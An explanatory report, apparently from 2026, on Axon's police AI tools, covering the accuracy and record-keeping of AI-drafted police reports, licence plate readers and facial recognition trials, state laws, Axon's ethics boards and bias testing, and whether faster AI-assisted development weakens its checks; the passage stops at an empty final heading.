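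In a later experiment that did cover accuracy, Adams et al. gave 80 reports from a randomised trial to 92 police supervisors, who had an average of nearly 22 years' experience of approving reports. Twenty of the reports had started as Draft One drafts. The supervisors saw no reliable difference in overall quality, but they rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy. Adams estimates that using AI would move an average report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th.

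The evidence for that drop is suggestive at best. The probability of a difference that large arising by chance was 3.8%, but the researchers tested six qualities. If AI affected none of them and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least one crossed the usual 5% threshold. All six estimates were worse for AI, which strengthens the evidence a little. But supervisors who dislike a report probably mark it down on several qualities at once, so the six results aren't independent.

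More worryingly, the supervisors approved about 22% of the reports in each group, even though they had rated the AI-assisted ones as less accurate and less complete. Their guesses about which reports AI had helped to write were no better than chance. A department that relies on sergeants to catch Draft One's mistakes should probably train them to look for what a transcript leaves out, such as gestures, injuries and objects.

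Adams describes the supervisors' scores as perceived accuracy. To find the real error rate, someone would have to check large samples of AI-written reports and of reports that officers wrote alone against the footage, and count the mistakes in each. Fair and Just Prosecution, a network of American prosecutors, complained in *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) that outsiders could not judge how well the product worked without published test results. Axon does test for some faults, and says it corrected a racial bias it found during development.

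The comparison with unaided officers matters because people forget things. *Cops are using AI to write reports* (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024) describes a case in Oklahoma City, one of the first places to try Draft One. A sergeant's draft included the colour of the suspects' car, which another officer had mentioned but the sergeant didn't remember hearing. Draft One can add true details as well as false ones, and the published studies don't show which is more common.

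### What Forbes found in Lafayette

On 22 July 2026, Thomas Brewster of Forbes published an investigation based on emails from the police in Lafayette, Indiana, a city of about 70,000 people. Forbes had obtained the emails through a public records request. Lafayette officers had spent seven months testing Form One, Axon's tool for filling in forms, and many of them thought it wasted time.

Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026), which quotes the investigation at length, describes complaints that Form One got names and number plates wrong even when someone had stated them clearly on the footage. One officer wrote that a simple form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes because there was so much to correct. The quoted emails are good evidence that Form One had problems in Lafayette, but poor evidence of how often, because they don't give a count of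 reports or errors.

Axon replied that Lafayette had "early access", when selected customers use a product before its general release. Kell reports the same defence from Axon, that the errors occurred while agencies could still give feedback.

This is a reasonable answer for Form One, because companies run early access to find faults like the ones the officers found. But it doesn't show that Axon has since fixed them, and Techdirt says that neither Axon nor the Lafayette police would provide information that might settle the question. Early access also does little to protect the public if officers are using the tool on real cases, because a wrong number plate in a report can send police to the wrong car.

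The reply doesn't cover Draft One, which Axon announced in April 2024. Hundreds of departments use it, so a Form One trial in Indiana can't explain the Australian error. The two products are easy to confuse because Forbes's headline and Kell's summary both refer broadly to AI that helps write police reports.

Techdirt argues that if Axon's simpler tool, Form One, can't copy a name correctly, nobody should trust Draft One to write whole narratives. That goes a little too far, because a narrative can still be usable with a slightly garbled phrase that would make a form entry wrong. But if Form One misheard the names, Draft One shares that weakness, because it also depends on speech recognition.

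### The officer who turned into a frog

In January 2026 an AI-written report from Heber City, Utah, stated that a police officer had turned into a frog. The body camera had picked up the sound of the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background.

The product was probably Draft One, though Heber City was also trying a rival called Code Four. The evidence is mainly SmarterArticles' statement that the local station FOX 13 attributed the report to Draft One. The sergeant, as quoted by Techdirt, refers only to "the AI report writing software".

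The frog error was unlikely to send anyone to prison, because any reader could see that something had gone wrong. The cause is more worrying, because the software had treated television dialogue as part of the incident. Dialogue from a crime drama could have added a believable threat to the report.

Heber City kept using AI and added more review. Sergeant Rick Keel said AI saved him six to eight hours a week. If each report saved him the amount of time that Kulkarni and colleagues give, he would have to write 16 to 22 reports a week to save that much. He may write that many, or his estimate may be too high, as many officers' estimates were in Manchester.

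### Why the first draft matters in court

Prosecutors use police reports to decide on charges and negotiate guilty pleas, and nearly all criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas. Fradella and White point out that the report is therefore often the main account behind the outcome of a case. Most defendants never have their lawyer question the officer in front of a jury.

When a report contains a false statement, it matters whether Draft One or the officer wrote it. If Draft One wrote that a man had a gun and the officer missed the mistake, the officer was careless. If the draft included only a command to "drop it" and the officer added the gun, the officer may have lied. Body camera footage can show that the statement is false, but finding out who wrote it requires comparing the first draft with the final report.

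In July 2025 the EFF published an investigation based on Axon's user manuals and records from dozens of police agencies. It found that Draft One didn't keep the first draft, so there was no record of which parts the AI wrote and which the officer added. Axon logged how officers used the product, but the EFF judged the oversight features too limited to show whether an error came from the officer or the AI.

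Axon compared Draft One to a word processor, which doesn't keep every version of a document either. But unlike a report typed by an officer alone, a Draft One report is written by both the AI and the officer, and deleting the draft removes the only evidence of which of them wrote a sentence. According to Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, the EFF took Axon's explanation to mean that the company didn't want police to have to give drafts to judges or defence lawyers.

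Some departments edit drafts outside Axon's software, where even a better Axon log would not capture the changes. In Aurora, Colorado, officers paste the draft into Microsoft Word, edit it there and then move the text to their records system, Westword reports.

Adams also argues that people remember a report better if they wrote it than if they only reviewed it, which matters because trials can take place a year or more after the event. He suggests that officers first dictate or write down what they remember, have the model tidy it up, and then review every sentence. This would preserve the officer's own account but use up some of the time Draft One is supposed to save.

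Smith said in 2024 that prosecutors didn't want officers on the witness stand to blame the AI for their reports, according to Murphy and O'Brien. In September 2024 the King County prosecutor's office, which covers Seattle, became the first in the country to announce publicly that it would refuse AI-generated police reports, according to Fair and Just Prosecution. Oklahoma City's police at first used Draft One only for minor incidents without an arrest, after prosecutors advised caution. Ross Jones (2026) reports in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* that a small but growing number of Michigan departments use such tools, and that Wayne County's prosecutor has also urged caution.

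Defence lawyers have another reason to want the drafts, because Axon makes both the Taser and the software that may describe how an officer used it. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, argues that a company could train its AI to leave its own products out of a report or to make them look good. Stanley describes an incentive and doesn't accuse Axon of acting on it, but outsiders could look for such omissions or favourable descriptions if the drafts were saved.

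### The rules in Utah and California

Utah passed its law, SB 180, in 2025. A police report written wholly or partly with generative AI must say so, and its author must certify that they have read it and checked its accuracy. Police agencies must also have a policy on generative AI. The law was already in force when the frog appeared in Heber City's report, so the officer would have had to check the report before certifying it.

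California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, is stricter. Each page of an AI-written report must carry a disclosure label, and the officer must sign a statement that the facts are correct. Agencies must keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report, along with a record of who used the AI and which recordings were used. The law also limits how vendors may use the data police give them.

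Draft One, as the EFF described it in 2025, did not save its drafts, so a California department using it could not comply with the requirement to keep them. Axon can add a way to save drafts without improving its language model, and once it does so for California, there is little technical reason to withhold the feature from police elsewhere.

In May 2026 Ferguson named Utah and California as the states for others to follow. It is unclear whether any other state has since passed a comparable law. The difference between the Utah and California laws could matter a good deal to a defendant, because a defence lawyer in California should be able to ask for the first draft and see what the officer changed, while one in Utah may learn only that the officer used AI.

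## Why are Axon's plate readers and facial recognition contested?

Critics object to Axon's plate readers mainly because the cameras record everyone who drives past and because the police don't always closely control who searches the records. They object more strongly to facial recognition because people can't change their faces. Axon has tested facial recognition on police body cameras but hasn't launched it as a product. The best-known surveillance scandals involve Flock Safety's cameras, though Flock's and Axon's systems are connected in Los Angeles.

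### How a plate reader network works

A license plate reader is a camera with software that records the plates of passing vehicles and compares them with police lists. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) has a large network, which the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) describes. In July 2026 the LAPD had access to 298 cameras on poles, 140 on the roofs of police cars, seven on trailers and about 1,500 inside police cars. The in-car readers are Axon video cameras that were already in the cars when the department switched on their plate-reading feature in 2023.

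When a car passes, the camera photographs it, and the software records the plate with the date, time and place. The software also checks the plate against "hot lists" of vehicles that are stolen, linked to a crime or connected with a missing person. A match triggers an alert on the computer in the police car. The alert doesn't include the reason the plate is on the list, so officers have to look that up. Under department policy, they should also try to verify the match before stopping anyone.

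The system keeps the record even if the plate isn't on any list. The LAPD's cameras read plates about 210.6 million times in August and September 2025, or 3.5 million times a day, and the companies store the data for five years. At that rate, five years of data would include more than 6 billion reads. An investigator can enter a plate number and see where and when cameras recorded it. For Axon's and Motorola's cameras, ordinary searches go back two years, and older data requires a special request.

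The LAPD also shares its plate data with 15 other California law enforcement agencies. Under their agreements, these agencies can't pass the data on, but they don't have to audit their own searches. The LAPD doesn't regularly inspect those searches.

Axon sells both fixed and in-car plate readers. LAist, a local news outlet, reported that police in Inglewood, a city next to Los Angeles, were getting both. Axon was to equip 25 vehicles with its Fleet 3 in-car system and supply 98 stationary cameras for light posts and other locations.

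### How drivers can come to harm

A plate reader can misread a letter or number, or get the state wrong. An officer can catch these errors by comparing the photograph with the list.

An out-of-date list is harder to spot. Suppose the police recover a stolen car on Monday and return it to its owner, but nobody removes the plate from the list until Wednesday. On Tuesday a plate reader flags the car. The plate in the photograph matches the list, so neither checking the photograph nor using a better camera would reveal the error.

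Mistakes like this can be dangerous because police may make a high-risk stop when they believe a car is stolen. In these stops, officers call for backup, draw their weapons and order the occupants out. The Office of the Inspector General found that officers used these tactics in 46 of the 68 stops that led to arrests after an Axon alert. Those figures cover only stops that ended in an arrest, so they don't show how often officers pointed guns at drivers who had done nothing wrong.

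Police officers can also misuse the archive. Months of sightings of a car can show where someone sleeps, worships or sees a doctor. An officer with an account needs only a plate number to track a former partner. LAPD users must enter a case reference and a reason for each search, but they type much of this as free text, which makes the records hard to audit. Department staff review search terms every month, but they check for compliance with administrative rules, not for misconduct. The department's audit division had published only one report on the system, in 2022.

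Wide sharing of plate data lets people outside the city use it for purposes residents never agreed to. California forbids its police to share plate data with federal agencies, but many people in Los Angeles fear that immigration officers will get it anyway. Los Angeles Council District 13 also objects to the use of Flock cameras to monitor protests and to help states prosecute women who seek abortions.

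In July 2025, LAPD staff checked for searches containing "ICE" (the federal immigration enforcement agency) or "immigration" and found none. That is mildly reassuring, but an officer searching as a favour to a federal agent could enter an ordinary case number instead.

### What the readers achieve

The LAPD's chief, Jim McDonnell, told the police commission in July that plate readers help officers find violent offenders and stolen vehicles and generate leads, Fortune (2026) reported. Police in San Diego, who use Flock's system, say it helps their understaffed department investigate crimes, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025). Both departments want to keep the technology, so their statements are weak evidence on their own.

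The Los Angeles review is better evidence because the inspector general works for the commission that oversees the police. The table shows what happened after alerts from Axon's in-car readers in August and September 2025.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts shown to officers | About 50,180 |
| Different plates among them | 5,911 |
| Stolen vehicles recovered | 337 |
| Plate matched, but vehicle not stolen | 161 |
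| Arrests | 74, from 68 stops |
| Pursuits | 9 |

Officers recovered 337 stolen cars and found 161 cars that matched the list but weren't stolen, about one for every two recovered. It is unclear how many of those 161 alerts led to a stop. Both figures come from Axon's readers, although Council District 13 cited them in a statement mostly about Flock.

The figures have other weaknesses. Officers entered the outcomes themselves, and Axon's software recorded "no action taken" whenever they didn't choose an outcome. When several police cars went to the same incident, the officers often entered conflicting results. The review also couldn't show how many of the 337 cars the police would have found anyway. A fair test would compare recoveries in similar areas with and without readers.

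More importantly, the table covers only live alerts. Detectives also search old records, for example to find out which cars were near a shooting, and the review didn't count the cases they solved this way. The two uses affect privacy very differently. A camera could produce alerts by checking each plate against the list and deleting it a second later if there was no match. Only the searches by detectives require police to keep billions of records of people they don't suspect of anything. A city that accepted the evidence for alerts could therefore still reasonably demand much shorter storage, at the risk of losing leads in older cases.

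### Fusus and private cameras

Fusus helps police get video from cameras they don't own. A shop, school or block of flats can register a camera so police know whom to ask for footage, or connect it so police can watch live. Control room staff can then see the live video alongside information from the police's own equipment.

Fusus could save lives. If someone reports a robbery, a dispatcher might see on a shop's camera that the robber has a gun and has left by the back door, and warn the officers on their way. The dispatcher might also see that nothing is happening and tell them so. Faster, better-informed responses are a large part of the case for Fusus, but it is unclear how much time it saves in practice.

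Critics worry that Fusus lets police surveillance grow without a public decision. A city council can vote on whether to put plate readers on streetlights, but if 200 shopkeepers connect their cameras to Fusus, each decides privately, and passers-by may not know that the police can watch. How much this matters depends on local rules about whether officers can watch at any time or only during an emergency, and whether the system records who watched.

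### The Los Angeles streetlight pilot

The dispute in Los Angeles began with Flock. In May 2026 a motion presented to the Los Angeles City Council (2026) called for no new agreements with the company. It argued that plate-reader errors had led to wrongful stops and arrests, and that Black and Latino communities had suffered most. On 11 July the LAPD let a three-year agreement with Flock expire, citing concerns about privacy, data ownership and security, according to Police1. Days later, Council District 13 complained that the department was negotiating a new contract with Flock.

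The Office of the Inspector General had just recommended that the LAPD stop installing new readers and signing new contracts until the public had commented and the department had reassessed its vendors. It also wanted the commission to approve a formal contract with every vendor, even when no payment was involved. California's state auditor had told the LAPD in 2020 to add data safeguards to its contracts.

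In September, the police commissioners nevertheless approved a three-month trial of Axon's readers. Axon would supply 30 cameras for free, according to MyNewsLA's *Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program* (2026). A subcontractor, Ubicquia, would mount them on top of streetlights in the west San Fernando Valley and power them from the lights. Axon similarly won police customers in 2017 by offering free body cameras. Because the trial is free, the city doesn't have to decide whether the cameras are worth the money, but the trial would affect privacy much as a paid one would.

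On 6 October the council voted 10–4 to take over the decision, which delayed the trial, according to MyNewsLA's *LA City Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026). Councilman Hugo Soto-Martinez and the council president, Marqueece Harris-Dawson, had proposed this. Jany's Los Angeles Times story, *LAPD's ALPR Pilot Program Put On Hold by City Council* (2026), referred to hundreds of devices, a figure that may include a later expansion. Jany also reported that the proposed contract had terms on data ownership, limits on use and regular audits. These terms partly addressed the inspector general's criticism.

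Soto-Martinez wanted more before any cameras went up. According to MyNewsLA's *Divided Council Approves License Plate-Reader Pilot Program for LA* (2026), he asked for:

- an independent audit of how the LAPD and outside agencies had used plate data in the past;
- oversight by the police commission whenever the department shares data externally;
- tighter limits on how many LAPD staff can use the system.

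Councilwoman Eunisses Hernandez said the oversight promised to the council didn't exist. She also accused colleagues of condemning federal immigration policy while expanding surveillance that could put immigrant families at risk.

Councilwoman Traci Park defended the technology, saying it kept communities like hers in Pacific Palisades safe and that the LAPD needed it because it was struggling to recruit and keep officers. She also said the system doesn't use facial recognition, record sound or identify drivers and passengers. That is true of the camera, but the police can look up a car's registered owner from its plate.

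A council committee recommended a veto on 20 October. A week later, the full council voted 9–6 in favour of the veto, which would have sent the trial back to the commissioners, but it needed ten votes, so the trial could go ahead. Harris-Dawson, who had co-sponsored the delay, was among the six who opposed the veto.

Councilman John Lee, who supported the trial, asked the commissioners to audit its results before expanding the trial or making it permanent. The audit would cover privacy, security, how long the LAPD keeps data and who can access it. The audit could test whether the safeguards work, but three months with 30 cameras may be too little to show any effect on crime.

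The dispute has since spread to other streets. On 13 November, LAist's *LAPD’s plan to install license plate readers on Western Avenue hits roadblock* (2026) reported that Council District 13, which Soto-Martinez represents, had declined a donation of plate readers and was considering cameras without plate-reading technology instead.

### Which scandals involve Axon?

The police officers in Kell's account who lost their jobs or faced charges for stalking former partners had used Flock's cameras. Kell lists several cases of harm before turning to Axon, so a reader could easily assume that Axon's products caused them.

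Kell also mentions two wrongful arrests but names no vendor for either. One was of a man accused of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in 2023. The report Kell links to concerns a lawsuit over facial recognition. Axon's facial recognition wasn't used outside the laboratory until December 2025, so it is very unlikely to have been responsible. The other was of a Florida woman who spent two weeks in jail after police wrongly accused her of a fatal hit-and-run. It is not established whose technology led to her arrest, so the case is not evidence for or against Axon.

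As these cases show, an officer could use any searchable archive of vehicle movements, including Axon's, to stalk someone. A vendor can make this harder, for instance by alerting a supervisor when an officer keeps searching for the same plate without an open case, but the police department also has to act on the alert.

Axon and Flock are even harder to separate in Los Angeles. Axon stores the LAPD's plate data in Evidence.com, which can't search it by plate number, so the department has searched it through Flock's software. The Office of the Inspector General found no written agreement with either company on how to protect the Axon data inside Flock's system, and couldn't tell how much of it Flock could see. The LAPD owns the data, and its contract with Axon forbids sharing it, but residents who trusted Axon more than Flock still had little reason to feel safer. It is unclear how the department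 has searched the data since its agreement with Flock expired.

Axon has nevertheless gained customers from the anger at Flock. In March 2026 Denver's council voted 7–6 for a one-year, $150,000 contract with Axon for 50 readers, according to Denver Gazette's *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon* (2026). Denver7 reported that Flock had shared Denver's data with other cities and with immigration enforcement. Axon's network would have fewer than half as many cameras as Flock's, so the police would record less. But some council members objected that the city hadn't yet written its rules for using the cameras. Lawmakers in Syracuse, New York, also voted to replace Flock's readers with Axon's, according to Central Current's *Syracuse lawmakers approve contract for Axon license plate readers*.

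Changing vendors can fix problems with a vendor's own conduct, such as sharing data without permission, but it doesn't stop a city's officers from misusing records or make the city delete them sooner.

### Smith's answer to the critics

Smith seems to accept part of the criticism. He told investors in August that "the critics aren't all wrong" and that any new technology in public safety goes through "an adjustment period". In the remarks Kell quotes, Smith doesn't say which critics he thinks are right.

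Smith's comparison with the early Taser suggests that he expects opposition to fade as people get used to the technology and companies improve it. That may happen, but the comparison is imperfect because police use a Taser on one person, who knows about it, while a plate reader records thousands of people who will never know whether anyone looked at the results. They won't find out just by getting used to plate readers, so Axon would probably need to offer something more concrete, such as search records that outsiders can audit.

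Kunins told Kell that he works at Axon because he is a progressive, not in spite of it. His argument that the technology holds both sides to account works well for body cameras, because footage can contradict an officer as well as a suspect. It works less well for plate readers, because they give the police information about drivers while telling drivers almost nothing about the police.

### Facial recognition, from pause to field test

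Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a set of numbers and compares it with the numbers for faces on a list. In 2019 Axon decided not to put it on body cameras because of concerns about bias, accuracy and oversight. The company continued to research it in the laboratory, according to *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025).

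Smith announced in December 2025 that Axon would test facial recognition with police in Edmonton, Canada. He argued that it had become much more accurate and that rules for its use were clearer. He also cited a survey in which 74% of American adults thought it could help solve crimes faster, though the survey did not measure whether it does. Smith called the test early-stage research and said it was not a launch.

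Up to 50 Edmonton officers began wearing the cameras on 3 December, according to Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). The system looked for 6,341 people on one watch list and 724 people with serious criminal warrants on another, Daily Herald reported. The cameras searched for matches whenever an officer was recording, and trained officers reviewed the possible matches. Another company, Corsight AI, supplied the software that compared the faces, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*.

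Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms when few of the people it scans are on the list. Suppose the cameras record 10,000 faces, and five belong to people on the list. If the system finds four of the five but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other people, it produces about 14 alerts, of which about ten are wrong. If Axon makes the system stricter, so that it wrongly flags only one in 10,000 but finds only three of the five, it produces about four alerts, of which about one is wrong. Smith said that Axon would choose this kind of setting and accept missing some people on the list. Axon also promised to have a person review every possible match and to immediately discard any face that didn't closely resemble someone on the list.

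These safeguards reduce the risk of a wrongful arrest, but the cameras still have to scan everyone in view to find the few people on the list. According to Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto lab, thinks the trial had no legal basis and called it probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada. Ben Henderson, the chair of Edmonton's police commission, disagrees that the trial lacked a legal basis.

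Alberta's privacy commissioner also objected that the police had started the trial without approval. The police replied that they had to submit a privacy assessment but didn't have to wait for an answer, Biometric Update reported. They submitted it the week the trial started, which left the commissioner almost no time to raise problems before officers began scanning faces.

A fault stopped the matching for a week during the test, and the police asked for three more weeks to make up for it. They were supposed to report on the results before going any further, but had not done so by April 2026, and it is unclear whether they have since. Without the report, nobody outside the project can tell how many people the system identified correctly, how many it got wrong or whether it led to any arrests.

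Accounts differ on whether Axon has entered the facial recognition business. Smith's statement and the police announcement show that Axon has tested the technology on the public, not just in the laboratory, but they don't show that a police force can buy it. In July 2026 Biometric Update reported that the Axon body cameras planned for Ottawa's police would have no built-in facial recognition. Axon's competitor Motorola has said it could also add the technology to body cameras but has held back on ethical grounds.

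### What the Axon Body 5 can do

On 24 October 2026, ten days after Kell's article, Axon (2026) announced its next body camera in *Axon Announces Body 5*. The announcement lists several AI functions, but not facial recognition. Axon hadn't yet set a date for the camera's general release.

The Body 5 Pro, one of the two models, has an extra lens for scanning driving licences. An officer can check within seconds whether a licence is valid and whether the police are looking for its holder, without walking back to the car. Smith said this was faster than writing the details down and radioing them in, which is plausible, but Axon gave no measured times. Scanning a licence is much less intrusive than scanning a face because the person has to hand it over and so knows about the check. But like a plate reader, it can go wrong if the list of wanted people is out of date.

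Axon also described two features of Guardian, its software for spotting danger:

- Escalation Detection looks for signs of conflict while a Body 4 or Body 5 camera is recording and sends an alert to Fusus, where a person watches the live video and decides whether to send help.
- Approach Alert uses the in-car camera to warn an officer when someone opens the door of a stopped vehicle.

Both features could protect officers, and Escalation Detection might also protect the people officers are dealing with if a supervisor steps in early. But the software might classify someone who is deaf, frightened or speaking loudly in another language as aggressive. An unnecessary alert could bring more officers to a situation that was already calming down. Axon's announcement didn't include error rates for either.

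The Body 5 has 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models, partly to run features that Axon hasn't built yet, and Axon says it will keep adding features to the Pro. The extra power would make it easier to run facial recognition on the camera itself. Smith has said the Edmonton results will inform future tests, including in the United States. A city that buys the Pro could therefore ask for a contract that bars Axon and the police from switching on facial recognition without a public vote.

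## Could faster development weaken the checks on Axon's police tools?

Faster development could weaken the checks on Axon's police tools, but there is no evidence that the AI mandate has caused a fault in any of the tools. Some checks can speed up too, because engineers can use AI to test more code. But outside advisers can't think through twice as many products in the same time if Axon doubles its pace.

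### From first idea to release

Axon seeks outside advice early, mainly from its Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which it set up in 2022. In 2024 the council had eight American and seven British members, according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. They included a civil rights lawyer, a researcher who studies how video affects people's judgment of the police, and two campaigners for criminal justice reform who had been in prison. Few members seem to test software for a living, so they are better placed to ask whom a product might hurt than to find faults in it.

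The council gives advice, and Axon does not mention it having the power to stop a release. The council reviews only "a limited number of early stage products per year", so some products reach the police without its review. Axon (2025) explained in an April article that in 2024 it began matching members to particular products and having them join the teams early. The notes to Product School's July interview with Kunins, *Axon CPTO on Building AI for Law Enforcement, Selling to Governments* (2026), describe the role of such outsiders as "a design input, not a compliance process".

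Early advice is useful because a design is easier to change before anyone has built it. Axon says the council had extensive input into Draft One. The company chose the name to remind officers that the text is only a starting point, and by default it limited the product's use for felonies and arrests. But members who spent months helping design a product may find it harder to tell Axon to drop it. The product may also change substantially between their review and its release.

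Axon tests its AI products for bias before release and monitors them afterwards, according to *Innovating Responsibly*, its statement of principles. The principles don't set a pass mark for the tests, and it is unclear who at Axon can hold back a product that does badly.

Most software companies also find faults by using their own products. Kunins did this at Skype, but "you can't dogfood a body camera" (Provn, 2026), because Axon's engineers don't do police work. Axon therefore relies heavily on giving customers early access. Some customers have found that Draft One does worse with long interviews, pursuits and loud surroundings, according to the ACLU, and those conditions are hard to recreate in an office.

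During early access, however, Axon mostly collects complaints from officers. An officer will notice a form that takes too long to correct, but nobody routinely asks the suspect whether the report was accurate.

Axon can also learn from officers' edits. In June, Axon (2025) described a plan to have a language model analyse edits to Draft One's reports, using summaries that a filter had stripped of personal information. If hundreds of officers correct the same kind of mistake, Axon could find it this way. But when an officer misses a mistake, there is no edit to analyse, and the mistake can end up in court.

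### How Axon lost its first ethics board

Axon set up an earlier panel, the AI Ethics Board, in 2018. Its 12 members included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, supported the board's work and published its reports.

Axon's AI ethics board could only advise, but the company often followed its advice. In 2019 the board concluded that facial recognition wasn't reliable enough for body cameras, and Axon agreed not to add it, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media.

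The relationship broke down over a drone that could fire a Taser. The board considered the idea for more than a year and in May 2022 voted 8–4 against even a small trial, in which police would have used the drone only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. Later that month, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced a much bigger plan to place Taser drones in schools and other public places and link them to AI surveillance, a use the board had never considered.

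In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Barry Friedman, who had chaired the board, said he had begged Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board. Nine members resigned on 6 June. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. But they could not accept that Axon had rushed to embrace Taser drones with surveillance while the board was urging it not to act hastily, and they objected that it had bypassed its commitment to consult them.

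Smith argued that the drone could save lives and that the public needed to discuss the idea, as Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reported. Axon halted the project anyway. The vote hadn't stopped it, but the resignations did, probably because they were public and embarrassing. In April 2023, Axon wrote that it still saw long-term opportunities for robots with less-lethal weapons.

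Axon announced the present council in September 2022. A year later, The Markup found that an Axon executive vice president led the council, although Axon called it independent. The Markup also found no public reports from the council or statement of its operating principles on Axon's website, and the old board's reports were no longer there.

Axon has become more open since then. It published a year-end report on the council for 2023, and later expanded this into a report on responsible innovation that also covers the work of its own staff. But a company's summary of the year is less useful to outsiders than the advice itself. For example, when Axon announced its facial recognition test in December 2025, it said it was proceeding "with insights from" the council (Axon, 2025). That leaves open whether the council supported the test. In 2019, anyone could read what the old board had recommended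 and see whether Axon followed it.

### "Left the scene" or "fled the scene"

Axon's checks have caught at least one serious fault. Kunins told Kell that while Axon was developing Draft One, the language model sometimes wrote that a white person "left the scene" and a Black person "fled the scene" in otherwise identical cases. "Fled" suggests guilt, so it could give a prosecutor a worse impression of the Black suspect.

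An officer checking a single report would be unlikely to spot this, because "fled" might seem a reasonable description of a man who walked away quickly. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares two reports.

To test a report-writing model for racial bias, a tester copies a transcript and changes only the suspect's race. The model writes a report from each version. If "fled" appears in one report and "left" in the other, the facts of the incident can't explain the difference. A language model's wording can also vary at random, so the tester repeats this with many transcripts and checks whether harsher words appear more often for one group.

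Axon says it fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, to change how it writes. It published its test results when it launched Draft One. Axon's *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024) describes a test that used 382 sample reports for each of five versions of the suspect's race: Asian, Black, Hispanic, white and a neutral control. Axon checked whether each report matched the transcript, whether it left out relevant facts, and how many incriminating words it used, such as "fled" instead of "left". It found no statistically significant differences.

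This is good evidence that Axon removed any large bias of this kind, but a small one could have gone undetected. Suppose the model still used harsher words for Black suspects in 1% of cases, or about four of the 382 pairs of reports. Four differences in the same direction could easily be chance, just as four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. Over 100,000 real reports on Black suspects, the same 1% would affect 1,000 people. Axon also didn't publish figures from before the fix, so outsiders can't tell how common the problem was.

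The test started from written transcripts, so it couldn't detect whether speech recognition made more errors with some accents than others. It also couldn't detect bias in what people say on the recording. If an officer sounds more suspicious when talking to a Black driver, the transcript will reflect that before the language model processes it.

A second Axon study partly addressed this. It used transcripts that didn't mention race, took the suspect's race from the report form, and again found no significant difference. But those reports described different incidents, so differences between the incidents could have hidden a bias.

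Unaided officers may be biased too. In a separate Axon comparison of 60 reports written with Draft One and 60 without it, the Draft One reports used significantly fewer "very active" words, such as "run". If officers choose loaded words more often than the software does, Draft One could make reports fairer even if it is still somewhat biased.

No independent researcher seems to have published a race-swapping test of Draft One, though researchers have run such tests on other systems. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tests 11 language models on 15 pairs of emergency scenarios, each pair differing only in a cue about race, gender or religious appearance. The researchers ran every scenario in English and Mandarin because earlier work had found that a model's biases can differ between languages. Draft One could therefore pass such a test in English and still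 be biased in another language.

Bias can also grow as reports pass through more software. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) includes a warning that when generative AI summarises police reports, it can amplify subtle bias in their wording. For example, one loaded verb in a draft might become a stronger accusation in a summary for a prosecutor.

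An outside team could test Draft One without seeing its code. Actors could record the same scene several times, changing only the description of the suspect, and a police department could run the recordings through Draft One. Testing real reports is harder because the EFF found in 2025 that Draft One didn't keep the original drafts.

Axon would need to repeat its test whenever it changed the language model, because a fix to one model may not carry over to the next. It is unclear whether Axon does so, and a team in a hurry could be tempted to skip the repeat test.

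### Would the targets produce more changes?

Axon's mandate could make its products riskier if productivity targets lead developers to make more changes to the software and the checks don't keep pace. More faults would then reach the police, and people outside Axon would suffer the consequences.

Chen and Stratton's data on several firms and He and colleagues' study of one company provide good evidence that AI increases the number of changes. It is less clear that targets cause the increase. He and colleagues saw little difference when the company announced its goal, and Axon may not be counting changes. A usage target could raise the AI bill without increasing the number of changes, and a target for fewer faults would push staff to be more careful.

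The number of changes is also a poor measure of danger. An engineer might replace the language model behind Draft One by editing a few lines, which could change how every later report reads. Rewriting thousands of lines of a settings page might not affect anybody's case.

### Can the checks keep up?

Code review often falls behind when developers produce more code, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied. If Axon's developers produce more code, its reviewers will probably face similar pressure.

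The best objection is that AI can do much of the checking. It can write tests, look for security holes and review code at any hour. The share of changes that developers had to undo at that company didn't rise. AI could also make bias testing far more thorough. Axon used 382 sample reports in 2024, but a coding agent could now generate tens of thousands of transcripts, vary the suspect's race, age or sex, and compare the results overnight. Axon could therefore work faster and still release safer products than before, if it spent some of the time it saved on tests like these.

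People may still check less carefully when AI helps them. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people looked for problems in generative AI systems and could have an AI tool draft their reports. They submitted 150 of 160 reports without changing a word. One participant said that with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". Some drafts may have needed no changes, but it is unlikely that so many people had nothing to add.

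The Ethics and Equity Advisory Council is harder to speed up. Suppose it can review five new products a year and Axon starts ten. If AI lets Axon start twenty, the share the council reviews falls from half to a quarter. Axon could appoint more members or pay for more of their time, but a target for its developers gives it no particular reason to.

Axon says responsible innovation "doesn't slow us down". That is sometimes true, since correcting "fled" before launch surely took less time than withdrawing the product afterwards would have. But an effective check will probably cause some delays, and in 2022 the board advised Axon to stop.

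### Would more faults reach the police?

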